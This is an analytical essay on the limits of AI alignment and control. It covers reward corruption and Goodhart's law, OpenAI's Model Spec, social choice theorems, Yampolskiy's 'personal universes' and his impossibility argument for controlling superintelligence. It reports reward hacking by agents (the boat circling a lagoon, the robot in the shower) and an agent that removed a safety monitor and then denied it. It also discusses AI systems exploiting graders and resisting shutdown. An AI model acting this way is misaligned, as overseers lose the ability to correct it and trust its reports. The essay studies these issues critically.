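Asking a person what he wants still requires assumptions, because his answer is also behaviour. If he chose the opposite of what he wanted, "stop" might mean "carry on". Machines that defer to people need assumptions too. A machine that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to let him switch it off, since his decision is evidence about his wishes, but only if it assumes that he tends to switch it off when he should. These assumptions are very safe in ordinary use, but less safe if the machine can influence the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss machines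 that manipulate people by pushing them into situations where they choose badly by their own standards.

### When a measure becomes a target

Scoring a machine's results avoids having to interpret people's choices, but the machine can score well without doing what people want. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Howe and Yampolskiy also quote the better-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

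*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat-racing game in which an AI agent scored points by hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race.

Brcic and Yampolskiy list Goodhart's law as unproved, and it does not hold for every measure. A chess program scored only on winning, for example, has exactly the target its designers want. Howe and Yampolskiy propose an unproved extension of the law that would weaken their own advice to detect ambiguity and ask for clarification. They predict that a sufficiently intelligent AI could use an ambiguity detector to learn to write ambiguous contracts and headlines.

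Everitt and colleagues do have a theorem. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the reward the agent observes, and they call the reward corrupted wherever the two differ. In their example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. This error always inflates the reward, so it doesn't average out over time as random errors would.

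According to the theorem, if nothing limits how the readings can be corrupted, no way of acting can protect the robot from doing badly. Every possible world has a mirror world in which all the true rewards are reversed but corruption makes the readings the same as in the first, so the robot can't tell which world it is in. Suppose it acts 100 times and each action has a true reward between 0 and 1. Whatever it does, its totals in the two worlds add up to 100, so if it earns 90 in one, it earns 10 in the other. If it leaves the shower to bake cakes, it may be giving up a real reward for a false one.

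Everitt and colleagues call this unsurprising, because the theorem allows readings that have no connection with what anyone wants. To restore the connection, they assume that some situations, such as the laboratory where engineers built the robot, are free of corruption, and that only a limited number of others are corrupt. They don't assume that every reading is nearly right, because in the boat race and the shower the reading is high and the true reward is low.

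Even under these assumptions, a robot that learns only from the rewards it observes may do almost as badly as possible. It needs other evidence about each situation, such as a supervisor's judgement or stories about how people behave. If five sources report on the shower and at most two can be wrong, the majority is right. Everitt and colleagues find that such evidence can sometimes completely remove the effect of systematic sensor errors.

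Another remedy is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among many high-scoring options instead of taking the highest. Suppose 1,000 options score above 0.9 and ten of them are corrupt. An agent that always takes the top score may well choose a corrupt option, but one that picks at random from the 1,000 does so only 1 percent of the time. Quantilisation works only if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and the agent gives up some performance.

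### OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies now combine written instructions with training. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave, and revised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The company treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, but not the only one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new section on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person intends.

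The Spec also limits how far a model should interpret what people want. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, but also against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has made. It should also ask when an instruction is unclear, and support human attempts to correct it or shut it down.

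In Yampolskiy's terms, OpenAI rejects both explicit control, where the AI obeys literally, and delegated control, where it decides for people what is best. OpenAI aims for something close to aligned control, where the AI acts on what it infers the user intends, but also lets the user overrule the inference. The angry email example also shows how a developer can supply a normative assumption in ordinary words. The Spec assumes that people sometimes act against wishes they would endorse on reflection, an assumption no model could have deduced from their behaviour alone.

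### What a written specification leaves open

Like any instruction in ordinary language, the Spec can be ambiguous. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the preamble should help where it is unclear how to apply the rest. The preamble is also in ordinary language, so it reduces the ambiguity without eliminating it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

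Publishing a specification also doesn't show that a model follows it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its new specification. It also reports that a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

OpenAI had measured compliance with the previous version of the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in it. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. These models are now old, and the conversations were simple, text-only and didn't try to trick the models, so the figures don't show how often a current agent would misread a consequential instruction.

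The grader was an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, which scored each response against the Spec and a short note on what counted as compliance. Researchers checked the notes by comparing the grader's verdicts with human ones on sample responses. This method is reasonable for a test, but a model trained to raise this score could learn to exploit the grader's errors, as the boat exploited the targets.

A model can also follow the rules without giving people what they want. In one of the test conversations, a developer has set up a chatbot that must always answer with a single haiku. A user asks for three so they can choose one for a partner, and the compliant answer is one haiku. OpenAI has good reasons to let developers set such limits, but a perfect score would show only that the model follows OpenAI's rules, not that those rules reflect what people value.

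## Combining the values of many people

Even an AI with complete information about what each person wants would have to decide what to do when people want different things. Since the mid-twentieth century, economists and philosophers have proved several aggregation theorems, each showing that no rule for combining people's preferences meets a certain set of reasonable conditions. Yampolskiy includes these theorems in his 2020 argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled. In 2019, he had proposed avoiding the problem by giving each person their own universe.

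### Voting in circles

Suppose a town lets an AI system decide how to spend its budget. It can afford a park, a library or a clinic, and three residents rank these as follows:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Library | Clinic |
| Ben | Library | Clinic | Park |
| Cara | Clinic | Park | Library |

Ann and Cara prefer the park to the library, Ann and Ben prefer the library to the clinic, and Ben and Cara prefer the clinic to the park. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so whichever one an AI system builds, a majority would have preferred a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

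The system could hold two votes, one between two of the options and another between the winner and the third. But the order of the votes decides the result. The clinic wins if the first vote is between the park and the library, and the park wins if the first vote is between the library and the clinic. Whoever sets the order, which might be the system itself, can choose the winner.

### Arrow's theorem

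Other voting rules might avoid the circle, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that they all have some defect of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that people might expect of a rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one:

- The rule works for any rankings people may have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a circle.
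- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called independence.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are at least three options.

The town example shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose the rule sides with Ann and Ben whenever they agree and Cara disagrees. They both prefer the library to the clinic, so the library ranks above the clinic. If the rule puts the park above the clinic, Ann has overruled the other two, since only she prefers the park to the clinic. If it doesn't, the park must rank below the library, and Ben has overruled the other two, since only he prefers the library to the park. Because of independence, the same person will win whenever the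 three split this way over those two options, whatever they think of the third.

This reasoning works for any number of people. The whole group gets its way because the rule follows unanimous preferences. Splitting a group that gets its way always leaves a smaller group that also does, so repeated splitting ends with one person who gets their way. A further argument shows that this person's power extends from one pair of options to all of them, which makes them a dictator.

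*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to AI systems trained on human ratings, and concludes that any rule for combining ratings that meets the theorem's other conditions must give all authority to a single rater. That follows, but the result only concerns rules. An AI system could still obey majority votes or a president's orders, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to disobey. Brcic and Yampolskiy class the theorem as a trade-off, in which people can't have everything they want at once.

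### Living without one of the conditions

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) mentions the huge literature on weakening Arrow's conditions. Giving up independence, for example, allows the Borda count, in which each voter ranks three options and gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their last. In the town, every option gets six points, and the residents could break the tie by drawing lots.

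The drawback is that people can gain by lying. Suppose the town adds a swimming pool to the list, which everyone likes least. Ann still ranks the park first, the library second and the clinic third, but the other two now rank the library first, the park second and the clinic third. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, the library beats the park by 11 to 10. If Ann lies and ranks the library last, it gets 9 points and the park wins. Jean-Charles de Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that he had intended his method for honest people.

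People may also not need a rule that works for every possible set of rankings. Three housemates might want the heating at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, each liking a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. Majority voting picks 20 degrees, which beats both of the others. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when the options lie along a line, preferences follow this pattern and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always produces a ranking with the middle voter's favourite at the top. Options such as a park, a library and a clinic have no natural order, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern.

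Arrow's conditions also leave out how much people care. Suppose the residents score each option from 0 to 10:

| Resident | Park | Library | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 23 | 16 |

The library wins, and a ranking by total score can never form a cycle. But this assumes that ten points mean as much to Cara as to Ann. If Cara cares three times as strongly about everything, her scores should count three times, and the clinic wins by 36 to 31. Arrow thought that such comparisons between people made no sense, and Amartya Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result without them.

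*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also casts doubt on whether preferences can generally be compared across people. Yet it gives an example of an easy comparison, in which one person's dislike of wearing a mask should count for less than another's wish to avoid severe illness. Rough comparisons like this could settle many of the cases that matter most, though not the close ones. Late in life, Arrow accepted that letting voters grade each option as "good" or "bad", instead of only ranking them, opens up possibilities that his theorem does not cover. This works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by each grade.

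### When the number of people changes

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley accepts that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems. He is more worried about theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The problem these theorems describe arises even for one person, with no disagreement to resolve.

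A theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius concerns welfare, meaning how good a life is for the person living it. A life with welfare just above zero is barely worth living.

| Population | Who lives in it | Compared with the one above |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at welfare 100 | |
| B | The same 1,000 at 101, and a million others at 1 | No worse, since the first 1,000 gain and the others have lives worth living |
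| C | 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good, since a few lose but a great many gain and all are equal |
| D | 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better, since everyone gains |

These steps together imply that D is better than A. But many people would also judge that a population of very happy people can be at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. On that judgement, A is at least as good as D, which contradicts the first conclusion.

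A machine with a single utility function gives every outcome a number, so its preferences can't be circular. It must therefore reject at least one of these four judgements, and a powerful machine would act accordingly. If it rejected the last one, it might try to replace a small, happy population with an enormous, barely contented one. Learning from people doesn't solve this, because a supervisor who makes all four judgements has circular preferences, and any utility function the machine learns from her will contradict at least one of them. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a machine while people disagree so much about which to accept.

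He recommends instead that the machine leave at least two comparisons open. If it is unsure only about A and D, the other three judgements still imply that D ranks above A. Alternatively, the machine could give each judgement a probability of being wrong. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so these probabilities must add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one of them must be 25 percent or more. For a circle of *n* judgements, at least one probability must be 1/*n* or more.

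When a machine faces an open comparison, it can ask a person, do nothing, choose at random or look for an option that is clearly better. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. If a hospital system waits for advice, for example, the delay helps determine who goes untreated. Still, he concludes with advice on designing machines and does not argue that alignment is impossible. A machine that consults people about its hardest choices also leaves them with more control than one that is certain of the answer. He conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with completely certain, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals.

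Eckersley points out that the same theorems apply to measures governments use, such as the "value of a statistical life" with which the US Environmental Protection Agency weighs risks against costs, and the quality-adjusted life years with which Britain's National Health Service compares treatments. Both organisations still function because their officials don't maximise these measures regardless of the consequences. For example, nobody at the health service proposes raising the total number of quality-adjusted life years by filling Britain with people who are barely content. An AI system could use such a measure with the same restraint, but its designers would have to build that in.

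### Whose ratings count

Companies already combine many people's judgements when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to score well with that second model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, imagine raters in San Francisco who find an answer helpful because it is direct, while raters in Tokyo find the same answer rude. They argue that no such training can achieve three aims at once for a large population:

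- Representativeness means that the system's estimate of how much people value its behaviour, averaged over the whole population, is nearly right.
- Tractability means that the data and computation required grow at a manageable rate as the problem gets bigger.
- Robustness means that the system almost always stays acceptable under disturbances, such as false ratings or unfamiliar situations.

They calculate that keeping the error below 0.01 and the probability of failure below 0.001 takes work that grows in proportion to 2^*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. Each extra dimension doubles the work, so fifty more multiply it by about a million billion. They also estimate that developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples, from rather similar people, and would need 10 million to 100 million to represent the world.

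The work grows because the system has to be right in so many different situations, not because the population is large. About 10,000 people chosen at random are enough to estimate the answer to one yes-or-no question to within a percentage point, whether the population is a town or the whole world. The definition of representativeness also uses an average, which can conceal a minority. If nine people in ten like an answer and the tenth finds it offensive, a system can estimate the average perfectly and still offend the tenth every time.

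Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they reason from the worst case and have not measured real systems. They estimate the error of present systems at about 0.3, which leaves "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits". Developers could also relax one of the aims, for instance by representing about thirty core values, such as human rights, or by preparing for a hundred realistic disturbances instead of every conceivable one.

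Some disagreements don't need a common answer at all. A chatbot can be direct in San Francisco and polite in Tokyo.

### A universe for each person

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes the most extreme version of this idea. A superintelligence would give each person a simulated world that they couldn't tell from the real one, and would keep adjusting it to their values. They could be a king or a slave, look for danger, or undo an action they regretted. Some people might enter as software copies of their minds, while others kept their bodies, which robots would look after. A journal published the paper in 2022 under the title *Metaverse*.

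On the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, Yampolskiy says that nobody would have to compromise on room temperature, and that two religions claiming the same holy site could each have one. Majority voting works well for room temperature, but the holy site is a better example because neither religion would accept a compromise. He considers it much easier to align an AI with one person than with eight billion.

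The AI would still have to work out what that one person wants, and Yampolskiy assumes someone will have solved that problem. It would also need a lot of computing power. He cites Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes, but a supercluster contains thousands of galaxies, so the estimate doesn't show how many universes people could run on Earth.

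The proposal also requires people to want to live in a simulation. Yampolskiy claims that the arrangement is strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's values to go unsatisfied. But a conservationist who wants real forests to survive doesn't want that, and a simulated forest wouldn't satisfy her. He suggests that users should probably forget they are in a simulation, to spare them the feeling that nothing outside their own mind is real. Forgetting would only hide from the conservationist that she hadn't got what she wanted.

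People also care about what others do in private. Suppose Vera would slightly rather not play violent games and badly wants Max not to play them, while Max would slightly rather play and badly wants Vera to try one. If each controls only their own world, Max plays and Vera doesn't, yet both would prefer that Vera play and Max abstain. Sen proved in 1970 that a rule that works for all preferences and respects unanimous ones can guarantee a private sphere to at most one person. Personal universes guarantee one to everybody, so they sometimes have to override a unanimous preference. That may well be the right choice, but the proposal still gives up one of the usual conditions, as voting rules do.

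### Company in a private world

Most people would want others in their universe. Yampolskiy suggests filling it with characters who behave like people but have no consciousness. In *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy accept that conscious characters would be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake, and that nobody may harm them. If the characters are conscious, their wishes matter too, and the AI has to settle disagreements between the universe's owner and everyone else in it. Using characters without consciousness avoids that problem, but then the characters she befriends don't really care about her.

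Real people could visit one another or agree to share a universe, with what Yampolskiy calls a "divorce" option. He accepts that each would then get less of what they want. A couple who disagree about how to live would have to compromise or part, as they do now. If one wants to leave and the other wants to stay, no arrangement of universes satisfies both unless the one who wants to stay accepts a copy of the other.

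Private worlds would also need some common rules. The 2019 paper allows a user to be a "malevolent actor", but on the Lex Fridman Podcast Yampolskiy rejects a game in which children are literally tortured. If the children in the game are conscious, somebody has to forbid the game and enforce the ban against users who disagree. Few people would object to that ban, but people would first have to agree on what to forbid and which characters are conscious, so they would still have to combine their values to some extent.

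### Who runs the universes

All the universes would depend on an AI in the real world that keeps the computers running, shares out resources and stops people from sabotaging one another's worlds. Yampolskiy told Fridman that aligning this "substrate" is "the only thing we need to solve", but according to his own thesis, nobody can guarantee a solution. He also argues that if an AI fails, the damage will be limited to one simulated universe and its virtual inhabitants. That could be true of an AI that runs a single universe, but if the real-world AI failed, everyone who had moved into a simulation could die.

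The proposal doesn't strictly contradict the thesis that advanced AI cannot be controlled. In the 2019 paper, Yampolskiy assumes a well-aligned AI and asks only how it could serve people who disagree. A benevolent superintelligence could also run the universes without anyone controlling it, though he would call that delegated control.

He still likes the idea of virtual worlds. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that, setting aside the risk of extinction, people without jobs could have a lot of fun in worlds run by a "substrate of intelligence". In the same interview, he called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence and recommended narrow systems that each do one job. A narrow system might run an entertaining virtual world, but it could hardly work out everything a person values and provide it.

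If personal universes would work given a well-aligned AI, then disagreement between people doesn't make superintelligence uncontrollable. If they wouldn't work, people could still have the AI follow an imperfect rule, as they do with governments. Either way, Yampolskiy's thesis has to rest on the difficulty of getting a superintelligence to follow any rule at all.

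## How the limits are joined into a proof that AI cannot be controlled

In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy gives two arguments that people cannot safely make a superintelligence do what they want. In one, he examines four kinds of control and finds a fault in each. In the other, he argues that controlling a superintelligence would require solving problems that mathematicians have proved unsolvable.

### The argument from the four kinds of control

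The argument about kinds of control has five premises and a conclusion:

1. To solve the control problem, people must be certain of being both safe and in control.
2. Any control they have is explicit, implicit, aligned or delegated.
3. Explicit control fails because no AI can obey every order.
4. Delegated control fails because the AI makes the decisions, and makes them by values that are not ours.
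5. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes and guarantee neither safety nor control.
6. So people cannot be certain of having both.

Yampolskiy describes this result with the words "can't be attained simultaneously with 100% certainty", but he ends the paper with the much stronger claim that no safe design for superintelligence exists. Even if every premise were true, the argument would not prove the stronger claim, because it is compatible with a system that is very probably safe and mostly under human control.

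The second premise is incomplete because the four kinds of control describe how an AI interprets what people want, not what it can do. A self-driving car with a top speed of 30 kilometres an hour can do less damage than a faster one, however it interprets the order to stop. Yampolskiy discusses such physical limits separately and calls them temporary measures at best. He also considers merging a person and an AI into one being, but expects the combined system to eventually discard the human brain as a bottleneck. Both claims are predictions, not parts of the proof.

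### The order to disobey

To show that explicit control fails, Yampolskiy imagines someone giving an AI the order "Disobey!" The AI can obey only by disobeying, so whatever it does, it fails to follow the order. He models this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on the self-referring statement in Gödel's incompleteness proof. He distinguishes this order, which the AI would violate by obeying, from an order to draw a four-sided triangle, which asks for something that cannot exist.

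The reasoning is correct as long as the order refers to itself. If the order instead means "disobey my last order", a car that has just been told to stop can comply by driving on.

The paradox does not depend on intelligence. If the tic-tac-toe program that Yampolskiy considers fully controllable accepted spoken orders, it could not carry out "Disobey!" either. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge this by limiting the proof to explicit control under "degenerate conditions", because it applies equally to controlling a human being or oneself. A soldier cannot carry out the order "Disobey!" but can still follow an officer's other orders. A woman who gives herself that order cannot comply, but she can still decide to get up at seven and do it. Brcic and Yampolskiy call the result counter-intuitive and conclude that researchers need a better account of explicit control, one that at least settles whether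 people can control themselves.

Their own definition of control, the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, suggests how to avoid the paradox. The order "Disobey!" doesn't name an outcome, so nobody loses anything they wanted if the AI replies that it cannot carry it out and waits for the next order. Such an AI still obeys every order that makes sense.

A better objection to explicit control is that people can give harmful orders that an AI is able to obey. Yampolskiy argues that this creates a dilemma. If an AI is protected against control by malicious people, everyone else loses the freedom to use it as they see fit, and if it isn't, people may lose much more than control. He treats control as something people either have or lack. But an AI that refuses to help make a nerve agent and follows other orders takes only one freedom from everybody. Making that refusal reliable is difficult,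 but the dilemma doesn't show that it's impossible.

### Handing over the decisions

Under delegated control the AI decides, so by definition people are not in control. Yampolskiy also has to show that they are not safe, and he does this by criticising one proposal, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would carry out what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were better versions of ourselves.

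Yampolskiy argues that people today would reject the values humanity would hold after millions of improvements. To put those values into practice, the AI would have to replace or rewire people, so present humanity would cease to exist. The improved humanity might also come to believe that having children is wrong, and die out.

The replacement doesn't follow. If the AI worked out that better-informed people would want far fewer cars, it could give people the information or build better trains without rewiring anyone. If people's wish to remain themselves would survive further reflection, an AI that followed the proposal would have to respect that wish. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to work out people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated", which gives present humanity some say in the method.

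Yampolskiy then generalises from this proposal to any AI that acts as an ideal adviser. He argues that an adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful, and that one with different values would have to force them on us. But an adviser can share our values and still be useful because it has better information and better plans, just as a doctor can share her patient's wish to get well and still help because she knows more medicine.

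Yampolskiy also writes that as long as a superintelligence's values differ from ours, "we are not in control and we are not safe". An example in the same paper suggests otherwise. Much more intelligent adults look after babies, and he says that this makes the babies far safer, though not in control. The adults' values differ from the baby's, and when a baby reaches for a hot stove, that difference protects it. He asks whether humanity wants to be looked after in this way or to remain free, which is a serious question but assumes that safety without control is possible.

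Yampolskiy's complaint about control is stronger. Yudkowsky wrote that at some point the AI would be set "irrevocably in motion", after which its programmers would have no special role. Yampolskiy objects that people should be able to undo that decision. Brcic and Yampolskiy repeat the objection and add that a safe system must stay open to information about people's preferences. But a system that people can undo is not under purely delegated control, so Yampolskiy's argument against delegation does not apply to it.

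### Between the extremes

Yampolskiy writes far less about implicit and aligned control, although most designers aim for something like them. He calls them "just intermediates" that trade safety against control.

Readers noticed the gap when von Wendt and Ellen published a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong. One commenter complained that it treats two extremes poorly while "handwaving the rest", and doesn't support the claim that nothing in between could work. The commenter agreed that controlling superintelligence poses severe problems, but thought the arguments were mainly about unusual meanings of words such as "control".

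The objection is sound. Bathwater at 5 degrees is too cold and at 90 degrees too hot, but this doesn't show that no temperature is right. To rule out a workable middle ground, Yampolskiy would have to show that every balance between safety and control leaves people with too little of one or the other.

His own description of the trade-off counts against his conclusion. He writes that giving an AI more autonomy makes it less safe, but he also argues that an obedient AI is unsafe because people give it bad orders. If both are true, safety is greatest somewhere between complete obedience and complete autonomy. He accepts that a system balanced this way might carry only limited risk, so the proof shows only that safety can't be guaranteed.

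In comments that the summary's authors passed on with permission, Linda Linsefors thought the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of the paper. Linsefors considered the survey of impossibility results from other fields more important. That survey is the basis of Yampolskiy's second argument.

### Sub-problems with no general solution

Yampolskiy starts from the valid rule that if solving one problem requires solving another, and the other is unsolvable, the first is unsolvable too. He lists results from more than a dozen fields and concludes that a solution to the control problem "would imply that multiple established results are wrong".

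The rule applies only if control requires what a theorem rules out. In 1970, mathematicians completed a proof that no procedure can tell, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A caterer who wants to seat 30 guests at full tables of four and six also needs a solution in whole numbers, and she can use three tables of each size. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because she has to solve only one easy equation and doesn't need a method that works for all of them.

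Yampolskiy's sub-problems can be similar. In each row of this table, the middle column gives a task that he or others argue is impossible, and the right-hand column gives a less demanding one that might be enough for control.

| Limit | Task said to be impossible | What control might need instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Foresee every decision of a more intelligent system | Show that it will stay within permitted actions |
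| Explanation | Explain every decision completely and understandably | Detect signs of a few dangerous intentions |
| Verification | Decide for every possible program whether it is safe | Prove it for one program written to be easy to check |
| Value specification | Infer a person's wishes from behaviour alone | Add assumptions about people, and ask when in doubt |
| Aggregation | Find a voting rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions | Agree on a rule that gives up one of them |

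Nobody has shown that people can do the things in the right-hand column for a superintelligence, and some of them may also be impossible. But the theorems are about the middle column, and even there the claim about explanation is unproved and the proof about prediction is not rigorous.

Yampolskiy considers this reply for verification. He quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote that if the task were to control an intelligent machine that someone had handed to us, "we would be toast". Russell's point is that engineers can design the machine to be controllable. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts that it will happen. About 10,000 people attend a leading machine learning conference, he writes, and up to 100 attend its safety workshop, so safety researchers make up about 1 percent of the field. If each of them is ten times as productive as a colleague, they do the work of 1,000 people, while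 the rest of the field does the work of 9,900, so their share is about 9 percent of the total. He concludes that there is a 91 percent chance that the first general AI will be an "arbitrary" program, to which Rice's theorem will apply in practice.

Attendance at a workshop is a poor predictor of who will build the first general AI. The developers of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, employ their own safety researchers. But Yampolskiy's worry still applies without the calculation, because these companies train large neural networks that nobody designed to be easy to verify.

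The calculation also doesn't connect Rice's theorem to the first general AI. The theorem doesn't rule out checking one particular program, even one written without considering safety. Such a program may be very hard to check because it is large and badly organised, but engineers might reduce that practical difficulty.

Yampolskiy points out that a single good argument would be enough, and that he offers many in case some fail. This works when the arguments have different weaknesses, but ten arguments that all depend on the step from "nobody can do this perfectly in every case" to "nobody can do this well enough here" are no safer than one. The variety of fields still matters, because success in one could make up for limits in another. If people had perfect prediction, they would hardly need explanations, and perfect verification would make up for poor prediction. The results suggest that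 people can't count on any one of these methods to make the others unnecessary.

### What control theory requires

Control theory seems the most relevant of these fields, because its theorems concern control directly. In this field, a system is controllable if a control signal can bring it into any possible state, and observable if its outputs reveal its internal state. Some very simple systems are neither. For example, a single tap that feeds two empty, identical tanks equally cannot fill one and leave the other empty. But this limit doesn't matter to an owner who only wants both tanks half full.

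Yampolskiy sets a similarly high standard for AI. He writes that complete control would include the power to set a system's intelligence to an IQ of 70 to 80 or 160 to 170, to remove its ability to remember faces, and to give it any moral code. That is far more than safety requires, because people can control a machine, such as a car, without being able to turn it into something else.

Yampolskiy relies especially on the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved in 1970. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. According to the theorem, a regulator that works as well as possible and is as simple as possible must behave as a model of the system. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot control it.

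But the theorem concerns optimal control, "not sufficient control", as Brcic and Yampolskiy point out. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has no model of the weather, the insulation or the people who open windows. The temperature is rarely ideal, but the room stays comfortable. Brcic and Yampolskiy would like a version of the theorem for regulators that are good enough. Without one, the theorem doesn't show how much people need to know about a superintelligence to keep it within safe limits.

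Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a controller with few responses can achieve. Suppose 12 different disturbances can affect a system, its controller has three possible responses, and under any one response each disturbance leads to a different outcome. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so the three responses together can produce it for at most three. The 12 disturbances must therefore lead to at least four different outcomes. The controller would need 12 responses to produce the same outcome every time.

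Yampolskiy applies this to an AI in the real world, where it can face an almost unlimited number of situations. He argues that the AI needs an almost unlimited range of responses to stay safe in all of them, and that any limit on such a system would make it less safe.

The law is less restrictive than this suggests. If all four outcomes in the example are acceptable, three responses are enough. One response can also lead to the same outcome for many disturbances. A circuit breaker, for example, cuts the power in response to thousands of different electrical faults. People could likewise try switching off an AI. Yampolskiy answers that an advanced system may resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it is off. That may be so, but Brcic and Yampolskiy list the claim that people cannot interrupt an AI as unproved in general, with results only under limited assumptions.

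Ashby also made the more troubling observation that a controller can never be perfect if it detects disturbances only through the errors they cause. A thermostat, for example, responds to an open window only once the room has cooled. If it held the temperature perfectly constant, it would receive no information about the window and could not respond. Such errors hardly matter when heating a room, but a method of controlling AI that depends on correcting errors works only if people survive the errors.

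Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related result, that each bit a controller learns about a system lets it remove at most one additional bit of uncertainty about the system's state. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Supervisors who see only a short summary of what an AI is doing can therefore make only crude corrections, although a crude correction, such as stopping the AI, may be the one they need.

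The physicist David Wolpert proved still more general limits. No device can control itself, no two distinct devices can control each other, and no general-purpose controller works perfectly in every situation. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the limits became much less strict when Wolpert allowed for chance. They conclude that nobody can completely guarantee safety, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". Ashby compared the law of requisite variety to the conservation of energy, which keeps engineers from attempting perpetual motion and helps them design engines that work.

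### Intelligence and control

Both of Yampolskiy's arguments draw on the simpler idea that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. He reasons that the mechanism controlling a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence. Controlling that mechanism would require another, and so on, so people could not build the first controlled superintelligence without already having one.

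In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) turns this idea into a proof by contradiction. If people had solved the control problem, at least one person could in some way limit what a superintelligence does. Only an agent at least as intelligent as a superintelligence can limit it, so that person would have to be at least as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.

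The proof depends on the premise that only an equal or greater intelligence can limit a superintelligence. Rudnick admits that no similar rule holds for intelligent agents in general. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has no brain, but it makes an infected ant climb a plant and bite into a leaf. The ant dies there, and the fungus grows out of its body to infect other ants. The fungus seems to act through the ant's muscles, since researchers did not find it in the ant's brain.

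Rudnick therefore restricts the premise to superintelligence. A fungus that controls ants does not contradict the restricted version, but it shows that the premise needs a reason why superintelligence should be different. The premise is also very broad, because it concerns any limit. An electricity company can limit what an AI can do, without outthinking it, by declining to supply another data centre.

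People might also limit a superintelligence in advance. Yudkowsky and Bostrom suggested giving an AI an instruction before it becomes superintelligent, in such a way that it keeps the instruction as it improves. Rudnick denies that this would be genuine control, but it would still limit what the later system does, which is impossible according to Rudnick's premise. Whether an AI would keep an instruction through so many changes is an open question, and we can't settle it by defining superintelligence.

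### Who has to prove what

Neither argument settles whether control is possible, and Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on those who say it is. He writes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before they invest in it, and that nobody has published even a rigorous argument that people could control superintelligence in principle. He says that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is possible could definitively refute his findings.

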